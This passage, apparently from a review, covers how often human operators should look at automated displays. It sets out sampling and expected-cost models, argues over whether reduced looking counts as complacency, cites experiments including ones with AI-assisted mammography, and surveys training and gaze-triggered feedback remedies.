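- for a signal with equal power at all frequencies up to W, ρ = sin(2πWt) ÷ (2πWt)

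Eisma considers a 0.48 Hz pointer with a standard deviation of 100 degrees and a limit at 100 degrees, last seen at 70 degrees. After 0.1 seconds, the pointer has probably moved very little, and the chance that it is over the limit is 3.6%. The chance peaks at about 24% after 0.47 seconds, then falls towards 16%, the figure for an observer who knows nothing about the pointer's recent position. The correlation between the pointer's current position and its last seen position reaches zero after 1 ÷ 2W seconds, here 1.04 seconds, which is when the next look is due under the 2W rule.

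Senders proposed that the observer might look when this chance is highest, or as soon as it passes some acceptable level. Jaime Carbonell's queueing model of 1966 added the cost of crossing a limit. Each look at one instrument makes the others wait, so the best choice is the instrument with the greatest risk:

risk of leaving instrument i unwatched = cost of crossing its limit × probability that it crosses

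Suppose an operator looked at two of these pointers 0.47 seconds ago and saw the first at 70 degrees and the second at zero. The chances that they are now over the limit are about 24% and 8%. If crossing the limit is equally serious for both, the operator should look at the first. If it is four times as serious for the second, the second's weighted risk is 4 × 8 = 32, compared with 24 for the first, so the operator should look at the second.

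Eisma and colleagues note that Carbonell and two co-workers supported the model with an experiment in 1968, but that the model has received little attention since. The Delft students tended to look at pointers near the threshold, which is consistent with the model, though they may simply have been slow to look away from a pointer that was about to cross.

The probabilities are hard to know for automated displays. The formula works for a pointer that drifts towards its limit in a familiar way. An automation failure may give no such warning, in which case a normal reading a second ago is weak evidence that the automation is still working.

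### Weighing a look against its cost

Carbonell's observer is always looking at some instrument and only has to choose which. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control, asked in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait before taking another reading when each one has a cost. A fresh reading helps the supervisor make good decisions, but it becomes less useful as it ages. If v(t) is the value per second of a reading that is t seconds old, c is the cost of a look and T is the interval between looks, the supervisor should choose the T that gives the highest:

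net value per second = (total of v(t) from 0 to T − c) ÷ T

Suppose a new reading is worth one point a second and its value shrinks exponentially, falling to 37% after ten seconds. If each look subtracts one point, the best interval between looks is 5.3 seconds. If it subtracts two points, the best interval is 8.2 seconds. If it subtracts ten points or more, the supervisor should not look at all, because the reading can never make up for the loss.

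Each look at the automation disrupts a harder manual task more, so by this reasoning a busy operator should look less often. The students who looked less at the automated gauges when tracking became more important may have been responding sensibly to an increase in c. To find out, a researcher would have to know how much tracking accuracy they lost with each look and how much that loss mattered. Sheridan's model has been tested less than Senders's, and nobody had evaluated it with an eye tracker when the first Delft replication appeared in 2018.

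### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

The most widely used model today is SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced in 2003. Its name stands for the four influences it combines. Salience (S) is how strongly a display catches the eye, and effort (EF) is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy (EX) is how often something is likely to change there, an idea that Wickens took largely from Senders's work on bandwidth. Value (V) is how much it matters to notice the change. In the usual form:

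attraction of a display = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The lower-case letters are weights. Researchers usually rank the displays on each influence and compare the resulting scores with each display's share of looks.

Suppose an automated gauge scores 1 for salience, 2 for effort, 1 for expectancy and 3 for value, while a tracking target scores 2, 0, 3 and 2. With all weights equal to 1, the gauge's attraction is 3 and the target's is 7, so the model predicts that 30% of looks will go to the gauge.

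This describes what people are likely to do. A display's brightness and distance may affect how often an operator looks at it, but they don't change how often the operator should. To turn SEEV into a standard, a researcher drops salience and effort and bases the other two scores on true event rates and the true consequences of missing an event, not on what the operator believes. In the example, the gauge then scores 4 and the target 5, which gives the gauge 44% of looks. An operator who gave it 30% would be looking at it too little, probably because of its position and dull appearance.

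That standard depends on the accuracy of the scores. It also depends on how the model combines them. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, which would give the gauge 33% of looks and make the same operator's sampling almost ideal. Effort can also be a good reason to move the eyes less, because they take in little information while moving. A share of looks, like percentage dwell, doesn't limit the time between looks.

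Expectancy and value are also hard to separate in practice. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and concluded that pilots looked most often at the most important instruments. Moray later suggested that pilots may instead have looked most often at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Nobody could check, because Fitts's team had not recorded the instrument readings. The Delft experiments did not test value either, since every dial counted equally.

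Designers can use SEEV without calculating a rate. Eisma and colleagues quote Wickens and McCarley's advice to make important events salient and to place frequently changing displays close together. Both steps bring how people tend to look at displays closer to how they should.

### A rule for rare failures

None of these models directly gives a rate for a display whose automation occasionally fails without warning. The following rule illustrates how to derive one, using invented costs.

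Suppose the automation fails L times a second on average, and each failure stays visible for D seconds. The operator looks at random moments, r times a second on average, and recognises a failure whenever a look falls on one. Under the earlier formula for random looks, the share of failures missed is exp(−rD). If each miss costs M and each look costs c, then:

cost per second = L × M × exp(−rD) + c × r

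Looking more often reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when a small increase in looking saves exactly as much as it costs, which happens when L × M × D × exp(−rD) = c. Solving for r gives:

r = ln(L × M × D ÷ c) ÷ D

This applies only if L × M × D is greater than c. Otherwise even the first look is expected to save less than c, so the best rate is zero.

For failures that last ten seconds, the table shows the best average interval between looks and the share of failures an operator looking that often would detect.

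| Failures | A miss costs as much as 50 looks | 100 looks | 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 minutes | 5.7 s, 83% | 4.1 s, 91% | 2.1 s, 99% |
| 2 in 10 minutes | 19.6 s, 40% | 8.3 s, 70% | 2.9 s, 97% |
| 1 in 30 minutes | never, 0% | never, 0% | 5.8 s, 82% |

The first two rows use the failure rates of the low- and high-reliability automation in the 1993 MATB experiment. If one miss is as bad as 100 looks, an ideal observer looks half as often at the more reliable automation and detects 70% of its failures, compared with 91% for the less reliable automation. A lower detection rate with more reliable automation therefore does not by itself show that someone monitored badly.

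When automation fails less often, the ideal observer misses a larger share of its failures but the same number in total. Nine per cent of seven failures and 30% of two both come to about 0.6 misses in ten minutes. As long as some looking is worthwhile, the best rate of looking leaves c ÷ (M × D) misses a second, whatever the failure rate. If operators miss more failures in total after their automation improves, this rule cannot justify the increase unless the costs or the visibility of failures have also changed.

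The results depend heavily on how bad a miss is compared with the effort of a look. Automation that fails once in 30 minutes justifies no looks if a miss is 100 times as bad as a look, but a look about every six seconds if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. In a cockpit, a miss could be far worse. If it were a million times as bad as a look, even automation that failed once in 1,000 hours would justify a look about every ten seconds. Anyone who judges that an operator looks too rarely, or often enough, is therefore assuming something about how bad a miss is.

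Making a failure harder to recognise on a gauge can justify looking either more often or less often. If only half of the looks at a failure reveal it, D in the formula becomes D ÷ 2. When a miss counts as much as 100 looks, this shortens the best interval for the less reliable automation from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds, because extra looks make up for the unsuccessful ones. For the more reliable automation, the best interval lengthens from 8.3 to 9.8 seconds, because each look is less worthwhile.

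The assumption that looks are random affects how often an operator should look. An operator who could look exactly every ten seconds would see every ten-second failure. For both failure rates from the 1993 experiment, this would be the best policy if a miss counted as much as 100 looks, and the operator would have no reason to look less often at the more reliable automation. Random looks are a fair approximation for people who have other tasks, but they build a human limitation into the "ideal" observer. A stricter standard would require operators to space their looks more evenly before looking less often counted as appropriate.

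### A minimum for drivers

A driver's situation changes too quickly for a single rate to serve as a standard. A driver may need to make several checks within seconds at a junction with a cycle path, but few on an empty motorway. In 2017, Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, who study driver attention in Sweden, proposed a different kind of standard called minimum required attention. Under this standard, drivers are attentive if they take in enough information to meet the demands of the traffic situation. They may spend the remaining time as they like, including on a phone or the scenery.

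A researcher applies this by working out what a driver must know at each point on the route, then checking whether the driver obtained it in time. Suppose a driver approaches a junction at 50 km/h and must give way to traffic from both sides. The side roads come into view 60 metres before the junction, and the driver needs 30 metres to stop. That leaves 30 metres, or about 2.2 seconds, to check left and right. The driver meets the requirement by making both checks in that time, even after looking at the radio just before, but fails it by staring at the road ahead throughout.

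The researcher sets the requirements in advance, so a driver is judged attentive or inattentive regardless of whether they crash. However, experts may disagree about what each situation requires. A list of required checks also covers foreseeable demands, such as traffic from a side road, better than unexpected ones, such as a sudden steering fault on an empty road.

For partial automation, this approach can give a very different answer from the expected-cost rule. The traffic at a junction is the same whether or not the car steers itself, and at Level 2 the driver remains responsible for supervising. If the traffic alone determines the requirements, the driver has to make the same checks whether the automation fails once a week or once in ten years. Under the expected-cost rule, the driver could make fewer checks as the car improved, and might eventually be right to make none.

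## Does looking less show complacency or a sensible use of attention?

How often an operator should look depends on how bad a miss would be, and the researchers who ran the first complacency experiments did not specify this. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that, without that information, nobody had worked out how often the participants should have looked, so nobody had shown that they were complacent.

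### Missing a failure and looking too little

Moray and Inagaki's argument has five steps:

1. An operator with several displays has to leave each one unwatched some of the time.
2. Even an operator who divides their looks in the best possible way will therefore miss some failures.
3. So a missed failure does not show that the operator looked too little.
4. To call an operator complacent is to say that they looked too little.
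5. Only a comparison between the operator's looking and a normative rate can therefore show complacency.

The expected-cost rule bears out the second step, since its ideal observer can miss 30% of failures or more.

An operator can also look during a failure without recognising it. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, attributes detection to how clearly a signal stands out and how much evidence a person wants before acting, rather than to how they sample the display. But sampling also matters, because nobody can recognise a ten-second failure that starts and ends between two looks.

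In 2003, Moray called operators complacent if they look less often than the normative rate, eutactic (from the Greek for "well ordered") if they match it, and sceptical if they look more often. A sceptical operator may catch every failure but neglect other work.

Whether an operator is sceptical or complacent depends on how bad a miss is compared with a look. If two failures occur in ten minutes and a miss is as bad as 50 looks, the best interval between looks is 19.6 seconds, so an operator who looks every eight seconds is sceptical. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 looks, the best interval falls to 2.9 seconds and the same operator is complacent.

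A miss is still some evidence of complacency. Suppose the normative interval is ten seconds, and operators look at random moments. Half of them look every ten seconds on average, which makes them eutactic, and the other half are complacent and look only every 20 seconds on average. The eutactic operators miss 37% of failures that last ten seconds, and the complacent ones miss 61%. If an operator picked at random misses one of these failures, the probability that they are complacent rises from 50% to 62%. After three misses in a row, it is 82%. But this calculation is possible only because the normative interval is given and everyone is assumed to recognise a failure when they look at it.

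Moray and Inagaki also objected to blaming the operator. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The MATB's green "OK" light, which stayed on throughout every failure, would be a fair example of such design.

The argument does not show that the participants looked often enough. Without a normative rate, nobody can call them eutactic either.

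### A normative rate for the MATB

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing rate. They searched for the way to divide looks among the MATB's three tasks that would give the best combined result.

Practised operators can take in a display in about half a second, but the participants had never used the MATB, so Bagheri and Jamieson allowed a full second for each look. An operator then has at most one look a second to share among the tasks. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the tracking target and the fuel tanks:

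x + y + z ≤ 1

Each task has a cost, which is the share of the job that the operator fails to do. For the gauges, this is the share of automation failures missed. For the other two tasks, it is the share of time that the target spends outside its rectangle or the fuel level spends outside its limits. Each cost is 1 if the operator never looks and falls to 0 at one look a second. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each curve is nearly flat at both ends, so that the first few looks and the last few make little difference. The best strategy has the lowest total:

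total cost = G(x) + T(y) + F(z)

The three costs have equal weight because participants had heard that the tasks were equally important.

Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study to find the shape of the curves. People looked at one task at a time, at intervals set by a metronome. Five people did a five-minute tracking session at each rate, and three people did four ten-minute blocks of fuel management at each rate. The fuel management results varied widely because people used the pumps in different ways, so the fuel curve is the least certain.

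The table shows the best strategy for highly reliable automation.

| Task | Best interval between looks | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 4.3 s | 23% |
| Tracking | 1.5 s | 65% |
| Fuel | 8.5 s | 12% |

For the less reliable automation, the results are almost the same, with a look at the gauges every 4.4 seconds.

One look every ten seconds would be enough for a look to fall within every ten-second failure. Either interval gives more than twice as many looks, perhaps because people sometimes need a second look to be sure that a wavering pointer has shifted, and must then press the key before time runs out. The interval also applies only to perfectly regular looks. An operator who looked at random moments, every 4.3 seconds on average, would not look during about 10% of failures.

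Bagheri and Jamieson use the optimum as a reference point for comparing strategies. They do not expect anyone to achieve it, because people have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard.

### Falling short and catching up

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to the gaze records from their repetition of the 1993 experiment. The group with constant high reliability had the worst strategy by the model's measure, and the difference came from how participants looked at the gauges. Their sampling of the gauges was significantly worse than the optimum, while that of the variable-reliability groups was not. If the model is right, the constant-high group was complacent by Moray's definition.

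After the third block, the group looked at the gauges more often and moved towards the optimum. By the eighth block, the cost of its looks was about the same as the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson again took this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to develop as people spend longer with reliable automation.

This conclusion relies on a different test from Moray's. By his test, a group that looks less often than the normative rate in the first hour is complacent then, even if it becomes less so as it approaches that rate. The improvement is a problem for the theory that a long run of successes makes people look less and less.

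The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The change over time across all groups did not quite reach significance (p = 0.09). The 46 observations in the test comparing the constant-high group with the optimum came from only six people.

When Bagheri and Jamieson considered all three tasks together, three of the four groups were significantly worse than the optimum. People in every group tended to look at the fuel tanks more than the model recommends and at the tracking target less. Perhaps nearly everyone divided their attention poorly, but the model may also leave out something people need. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that operators probably check a tank more often as it approaches its limit, and that people look more often after a control action to see its effect, neither of which the model includes.

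The constant-high group looked less at the gauges but did not do measurably better at the other tasks, which is stronger evidence of neglect. If these participants had moved their attention to more pressing work, that work should have improved. This argument doesn't require a precise estimate of the harm from a miss. However, a small improvement could easily go undetected in groups of six, and participants may have used the time to rest their eyes. Whether resting was sensible depends on how much weight an operator's effort has in the standard.

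### Why reliability drops out of the model

In the model, an operator should look equally often at automation that leaves two failures in ten minutes and automation that leaves seven, because the penalty depends on the share of failures missed. Missing both of two failures is therefore as bad as missing all seven.

Let n be the number of failures in a block and k the cost of missing one. A model that counted failures would minimise:

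total cost = k × n × G(x) + T(y) + F(z)

Bagheri and Jamieson's formula is the same except that k × n always equals 1, so the penalty for each missed failure is 1/2 when there are two failures and 1/7 when there are seven. This makes a miss 3.5 times as bad when the automation is more reliable. If a miss were equally bad in both cases, the gauges would have only two-sevenths as much weight with the more reliable automation, and the operator should look at them less.

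Either way of counting can be reasonable. Participants told that three tasks are equally important might conclude that catching the gauge failures is worth a third of their result, however many failures occur. An airline would care more about how many failures its crews miss in a year.

Bagheri and Jamieson recognised part of this problem. They noted that operators more often look and find nothing when automation is reliable, and that the model accounts for these looks only indirectly, as time taken from the other tasks. They also cited a 1963 argument by the vigilance researchers Jerison and Wing that detecting a signal rewards looking. They therefore suggested that less reliable automation might lead to better monitoring.

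Better monitoring doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed failures, because the number missed also depends on how many failures occur. An operator who faces seven failures and catches five misses two, the same number as an operator who faces two and catches neither.

Bagheri and Jamieson also questioned, more convincingly, whether the gauges needed automating at all, because a person looking at them at the optimal rate could catch almost every malfunction by hand and still do well at the other tasks. An experiment in which automation saves little work may not show much about how people divide their attention when they need its help.

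The equal weights also matter when comparing experiments, because the 1993 instructions put tracking and fuel management first, which implies that the gauges deserved less weight. The same rate of looking could therefore be complacent under Bagheri and Jamieson's instructions and eutactic under the 1993 ones.

### Counting the checks that a diagnosis needs

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that researchers need a standard to identify complacency, but they doubt that a signal's bandwidth can provide one except for simple displays. Senders could assign a bandwidth to each of his dials because its pointer moved continuously. An autopilot's mode, however, may stay the same for an hour and then change at a critical moment, and a computer's diagnosis of a fault has no bandwidth in any useful sense.

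Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a different standard, based on which information a person needs rather than how often they look. Twenty-four people supervised a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. For each diagnosis, the researchers identified the readings needed to verify it and compared them with the readings participants inspected. For example, someone who inspects three of the four readings needed to confirm a leak has made 75% of the necessary checks and may still have overlooked a different fault.

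Participants generally made fewer checks than they needed. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, some of them followed it, and these errors were associated with particularly incomplete checking. But incomplete checking did not always lead to an error.

This standard avoids the circularity in the early experiments. Bahner and colleagues could call a participant complacent even if the aid had never misled that person, because they had set the necessary checks in advance. The standard also suits tasks where the timing of looks matters less than whether the person has seen all the evidence.

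However, the standard treats every omitted check as neglect, however long the check takes. Suppose a full verification takes 30 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses. An operator who always verifies will spend 50 minutes on checks for each error they find. That time could be well spent if a wrong repair would endanger a crew, but not if the operator can easily reverse the repair. If the operator's instructions require full verification, the standard measures whether they followed the instructions, but not whether the instructions make good use of their time.

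### Complacency as a folk model

*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) questions whether complacency is a scientific idea. The paper uses complacency as its main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers adopt without breaking it down into things they can measure.

One of their objections is that folk models replace one label with another. SKYbrary lists several definitions of complacency that do this. Someone who explains a missed warning by the controller's self-satisfaction still has to explain what self-satisfaction is, and how it made the controller look less.

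Dekker and Hollnagel also object that nobody can prove such an explanation wrong. If an investigator calls an operator complacent for missing a failure, but would have called the same operator alert for catching it, the label will always fit the outcome.

Finally, they argue that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant for. Aerossurance's article gives an example from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which examined accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In a 2015 incident near Doncaster, a team narrowly escaped an accident when they walked back along the railway after lunch without having trains stopped, because they had done the same earlier without trouble. The team agreed that complacency was a factor. But they were not supervising automation,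 and calling them complacent adds little to saying that they expected the second walk to go like the first.

These objections are much stronger against definitions based on self-satisfaction than against those based on looking. An eye tracker can measure how often an operator looks, and a researcher who has set a normative rate beforehand can find that the operator met it. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommend studying how people perform instead of inferring uncertain states of mind, and a gaze record does that. But without a rate set in advance, a researcher can always decide after a miss that the operator should have looked more, so the objection that the explanation can't be proved wrong applies to gaze as well.

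Defenders of ideas related to complacency, such as mental workload and trust in automation, reply that many experiments support these ideas and that researchers can measure them. This is a good answer to the claim that an everyday term can never become a scientific one, but it doesn't establish how often someone should look at a display.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, goes further and calls complacency "nonsense", citing Moray and Inagaki. Moray and Inagaki's argument does not support such a strong conclusion. They set out what a researcher would have to know to show that someone was complacent, and Moray later defined the term by comparison with a normative sampling rate.

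Dekker is more persuasive about how people use the word "complacency" outside the laboratory. He repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning about circular explanations, in which people say a crew lost situation awareness (its grasp of what is going on) because it was complacent, then cite that loss as the evidence of complacency. According to Dekker, US investigators combined the two terms in this way to explain why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, in an accident that killed 49 people.

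Another researcher, De Winter, had proposed defining such terms only by what a particular test measures. "Complacent" would then mean only "looked less often than the stated rate". Dekker replies that investigators and courts don't read the terms that way, and may treat them as evidence of negligence. This is a good reason to choose the word carefully, but it is irrelevant to how often operators look or should look.

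### Radiologists who look less at most of the image

Looking less is not always a lapse. Research on mammography, the use of X-rays to screen for breast cancer, shows that people can narrow their search without detecting less. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI software to help them find cancer. Twelve radiologists read images from 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without. They came from 10 institutions and had between four and 32 years of experience, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025).

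With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately. Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search.

The improvement may be smaller than that suggests. *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, describes the error rates as unchanged and warns against relying too much on AI. The improvement and the unchanged error rates can both be true if radiologists rated cancers as more suspicious and healthy tissue as less so, but these changes rarely altered the decision to call a woman back.

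The study shows that looking less at most of an image need not make detection worse. It is weaker evidence about complacency, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers and colleagues themselves noted that AI could direct radiologists' eyes to the areas it marks and so contribute to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily.

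AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study published in *Radiology*. It reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also made fewer fixations and looked for less time. This resembles an operator who checks the gauges less because no warning light has come on.

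Radiologists can benefit from AI overall and still do much worse when it fails. Let q be the share of cancers that the AI marks correctly, g the increase in radiologists' sensitivity for those cancers, and h the decrease for cancers that the AI misses. The overall change in sensitivity is:

change = q × g − (1 − q) × h

Suppose h is 32 percentage points, as in the second study. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, radiologists benefit overall if g exceeds 3.6 points. If it marks 80%, g must exceed 8 points. A researcher who tested only the cancers that the AI missed would therefore see neglect in behavior that might look like a sensible division of attention across a normal mixture.

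Even if radiologists do better overall with AI and a narrower search, they might do better still if they searched the whole breast before seeing the AI's marks. According to RSNA, which publishes the journal, Gommers and colleagues are now studying whether to show the AI's results as soon as a case opens or only on request. They are also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists can use it only when it is likely to help.

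Mammograms also differ from the displays in most complacency experiments because the image doesn't change. A radiologist who has neglected one area can go back to it, but an operator who looks away from a gauge for ten seconds may miss the whole failure.

### Findings that fit each explanation

Several results fit a sensible division of attention. When the researchers in Sato's experiment made tracking more important, the students looked less at both the automated gauges and the manual fuel task. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, people looked more at the gauges when their alarm missed more malfunctions. Complacency can also explain that result, but it does not explain why Sato's students reduced their time looking at the fuel task, which had no automation, by the same proportion as their time looking at the gauges.

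The results of the 1993 experiment are harder to explain as good judgement. Participants whose automation had constant reliability and failed seven times per block missed almost five of those failures. When reliability varied, the automation failed 4.5 times per block on average, and participants missed fewer than one failure while doing equally well at the manual tasks. It is difficult to see what would justify missing so many more failures with no benefit to the other tasks. But the experiment did not record gaze, and Bagheri and Jamieson did not find this problem in their own group with constant low reliability.

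People who divided their gaze equally among three displays of different reliability probably looked at the best display more than they needed to and at the worst one too little, so neither complacency nor a sensible use of attention alone describes their behavior. Neither explains why drivers hit an object they were looking at, because those drivers had looked enough but did not expect to have to act.

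### Tests that could separate them

Researchers could test whether operators respond sensibly to the failure rate without knowing exactly how much a look costs them. If only the failure rate L differs between two groups, and each failure stays visible for D seconds, the unknown costs in the expected-cost rule cancel:

difference in looks per second = ln(L₁ ÷ L₂) ÷ D

With seven failures in one group's blocks, two in the other's, and ten seconds to see each failure, the lower failure rate justifies 7.5 fewer looks a minute (0.125 a second). If the group with reliable automation looked 20 fewer times a minute, the lower failure rate would justify only part of that reduction. This holds if some looking is worthwhile for both groups and every look at a failure reveals it. If only half of those looks reveal the failure, the justified difference doubles to 15 looks a minute.

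An experimenter could also deduct money for each miss and vary the amount. Under the same rule, operators who were weighing the costs should add ln(10) ÷ 10 looks a second, or about 14 a minute, when the penalty is ten times as large. If they had time to look more but barely changed how often they looked, habit or complacency would be a better explanation.

Asking participants how reliable they think the automation is would help to separate bad judgement from bad information. Someone who believes that the automation misses one malfunction in 100, when it really misses one in eight, may look often enough for their own estimate but too little for the true failure rate. By Moray's definition, this person is complacent if the researcher bases the normative rate on the true failure rate, and eutactic if the researcher bases it on the person's estimate. Accurate information should make this person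 look more often, but someone who already knows the true failure rate and still looks too little needs a different remedy.

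## Can training, display design or feedback make operators look more often?

Several remedies have helped operators catch more failures, but few of the studies recorded whether operators also looked more often. In the MATB, handing the automated task back to participants for ten minutes worked well, but extra practice and a more central display did not. Systems that track operators' eyes and prompt them to check the display try to change looking directly, but researchers have tested few of these systems on people.

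### Extra practice

Practice could help if it made the manual tasks easier and so left more time to look at the automated gauges. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 people either 30 or 60 minutes of training on the MATB with the gauges automated, then tested them for an hour. The group with longer training detected 51% of the automation failures, and the other group 49%. Scores varied so widely that the effect of the extra half-hour could plausibly be anywhere from an eight-percentage-point drop in detection to an 11-point rise.

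Longer training sped up people's responses to the failures they noticed and improved their fuel management, but it didn't help them notice more failures. Perhaps the extra half-hour with automation that usually worked also taught them something unhelpful. Practising by hand avoids that problem, but Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and Singh in which extra manual practice made no difference to complacency. Singh's group had also found no benefit from extra practice in 2001.

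Variable-priority training changes which task matters most from one practice run to the next, so people learn to shift their attention instead of settling into one routine. Metzger and colleagues tested it in 2000 and found only a trend towards less complacency.

### Teaching people where to look

Another approach is to teach trainees to scan the instruments the way an expert does. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes a 1999 project by Bellenkes in which cues showed trainees where to look. The trainees did not control the aircraft better, and they stopped following the expert's scan once the cues disappeared.

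Bellenkes then taught people with no flight experience how an aircraft responds to its controls, knowledge that helps a pilot predict which instruments will change. These novices did much better than the more experienced pilots in the two earlier experiments. Other differences between the experiments could explain part of that gap, but the result suggests that knowing what to expect may be more useful than copying an expert's eye movements.

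Froger and colleagues (2018) trained people to look at a display for no more than two seconds at a time. After two seconds, some participants got a cue but could keep looking, while others got a cue that covered the display. Straight after training, there was no difference in how often people exceeded the limit. A day later, those whose display had been covered exceeded it less often than an untrained group, but they did no better at the tasks themselves.

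Helicopter pilots in a 2011 study by Potter learned to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from a target altitude. In a simulator, they made more of these calls than pilots without this training, but missed their target altitudes as often and by as much. With 11 pilots in each group, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

Training that covers understanding as well as looking has had better results. In ESSAI, a European project, 16 two-pilot airline crews flew in a simulator before and after training. Half had ordinary training. The others learned how to seek information, interpret it and think ahead, and practised in the simulator with detailed debriefings. Raters scored whether crews noticed, understood and anticipated key events, and only the crews with the special training improved. The ratings don't show whether these pilots looked at their instruments more often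 or learned more from each look.

Experiencing failures in training can also help. In Bahner and colleagues' process-control experiment, people who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later skipped fewer of the necessary checks. Mumaw and colleagues say that simply urging pilots to stay vigilant is unlikely to do much, because attention to a monitoring task can fade within 15 minutes.

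### Making people answer for their decisions

People may check automation more carefully if they expect to have to justify their performance. In an experiment with 181 participants, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people who had to answer for their overall accuracy checked more and made fewer errors.

This was harder to achieve with professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance in simulated flights and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of their assigned condition. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also linked the benefit to people's own sense of accountability.

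Airline pilots are already accountable for every flight, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. The pilots who felt most accountable may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case making others feel accountable would not have the same effect.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with Skitka's result, which was a reduction in errors and not their elimination.

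### Moving the display

The SEEV model predicts that people will look more at a display that takes less effort to reach. In the earlier example, cutting the automated gauge's effort score from 2 to 0 would raise its predicted share of looks from 30% to 42%. This change would not affect how often the gauge shows something new or how much it matters to miss it.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, found that people still monitored automated gauges poorly when the gauges were in the centre of the screen. Duley and colleagues found the same when they laid the gauges over the tracking target. Both results concern detection, so a central gauge may still attract more looks, but those looks do not help if the operator isn't expecting to find anything.

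### Handing the task back

Operators who have lost the habit of checking an automated task might regain it by doing the task by hand for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three 30-minute sessions on the MATB. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, while in another group only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The remaining participants kept the automation throughout.

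All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with automation. Two groups then worked manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures than before during the next 40 minutes or so of automation.

Detection may have improved because participants started looking at the gauges more often, or because the manual period reminded them what a shifted pointer looks like. The detection scores are consistent with both explanations, but Avril and colleagues found that periodic manual control reduced the decline in looking, which gives some support to the first.

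Handing the task back only to poor monitors saves the others some work, but it would be difficult outside a laboratory. The experimenters knew when the automation had failed, so they could count the failures each person missed. A real system that could detect a silent failure could simply announce it. An airline or plant could instead test operators with artificial failures, provided that these were safe and operators could not tell them from real ones.

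In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tried to use brain activity to choose the right moment to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic control. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 40 students and calculated an engagement index every two seconds from the strength of different brain rhythms. For half of the students, the index controlled the switching. Each of the others received the same switches at the same times as a partner in the first group, whatever their own brain activity.

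The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, including in monitoring for automation failures. This is consistent with the 1996 result, because both groups had periods of manual control and the experiment tested only the timing. The students also took back manual control of the tracking task rather than of the automated gauges they were supposed to monitor. In a second experiment, students who switched on the automation themselves managed the fuel less well and reported more workload than partners who had the same switches made for them.

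### Prompts triggered by gaze

An eye tracker can measure how long a display has gone unwatched and prompt the operator before the gap gets too long. Fortmann, Suck and colleagues, in *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots*, describe a system of this kind from a European cockpit project called A-PiMod. It works as follows:

1. A head-mounted eye tracker records which display the pilot is looking at, or whether the pilot is looking outside. A look has to last at least 200 milliseconds to count.
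2. Software identifies the phase of flight, such as cruise or landing, from the state of the aircraft and its surroundings.
3. For each display, the software compares the time since the last look with a maximum set in advance for that phase.
4. It combines the result with the display's relevance in that phase, on a scale from 0 to 1, to give a score for how urgently the display needs attention.
5. When a score passes a threshold, a tablet in the middle of the cockpit tells the pilot what to check. A colour from green to red shows how urgent the most neglected display is.

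With the formula's two adjustable weights set to 1, the score is:

urgency = relevance × (time since last look ÷ maximum time)

The ratio stops rising when it reaches 1. The table applies the formula to a pilot on approach. The relevance levels and maximum times come from Fortmann and colleagues, but the times since the last look are invented.

| Source | Relevance | Maximum time | Time since last look | Urgency |
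|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary flight display | 1.0 | 30 s | 6 s | 0.20 |
| Navigation display | 0.9 | 60 s | 48 s | 0.72 |
| Aircraft systems display | 0.4 | 180 s | 180 s | 0.40 |
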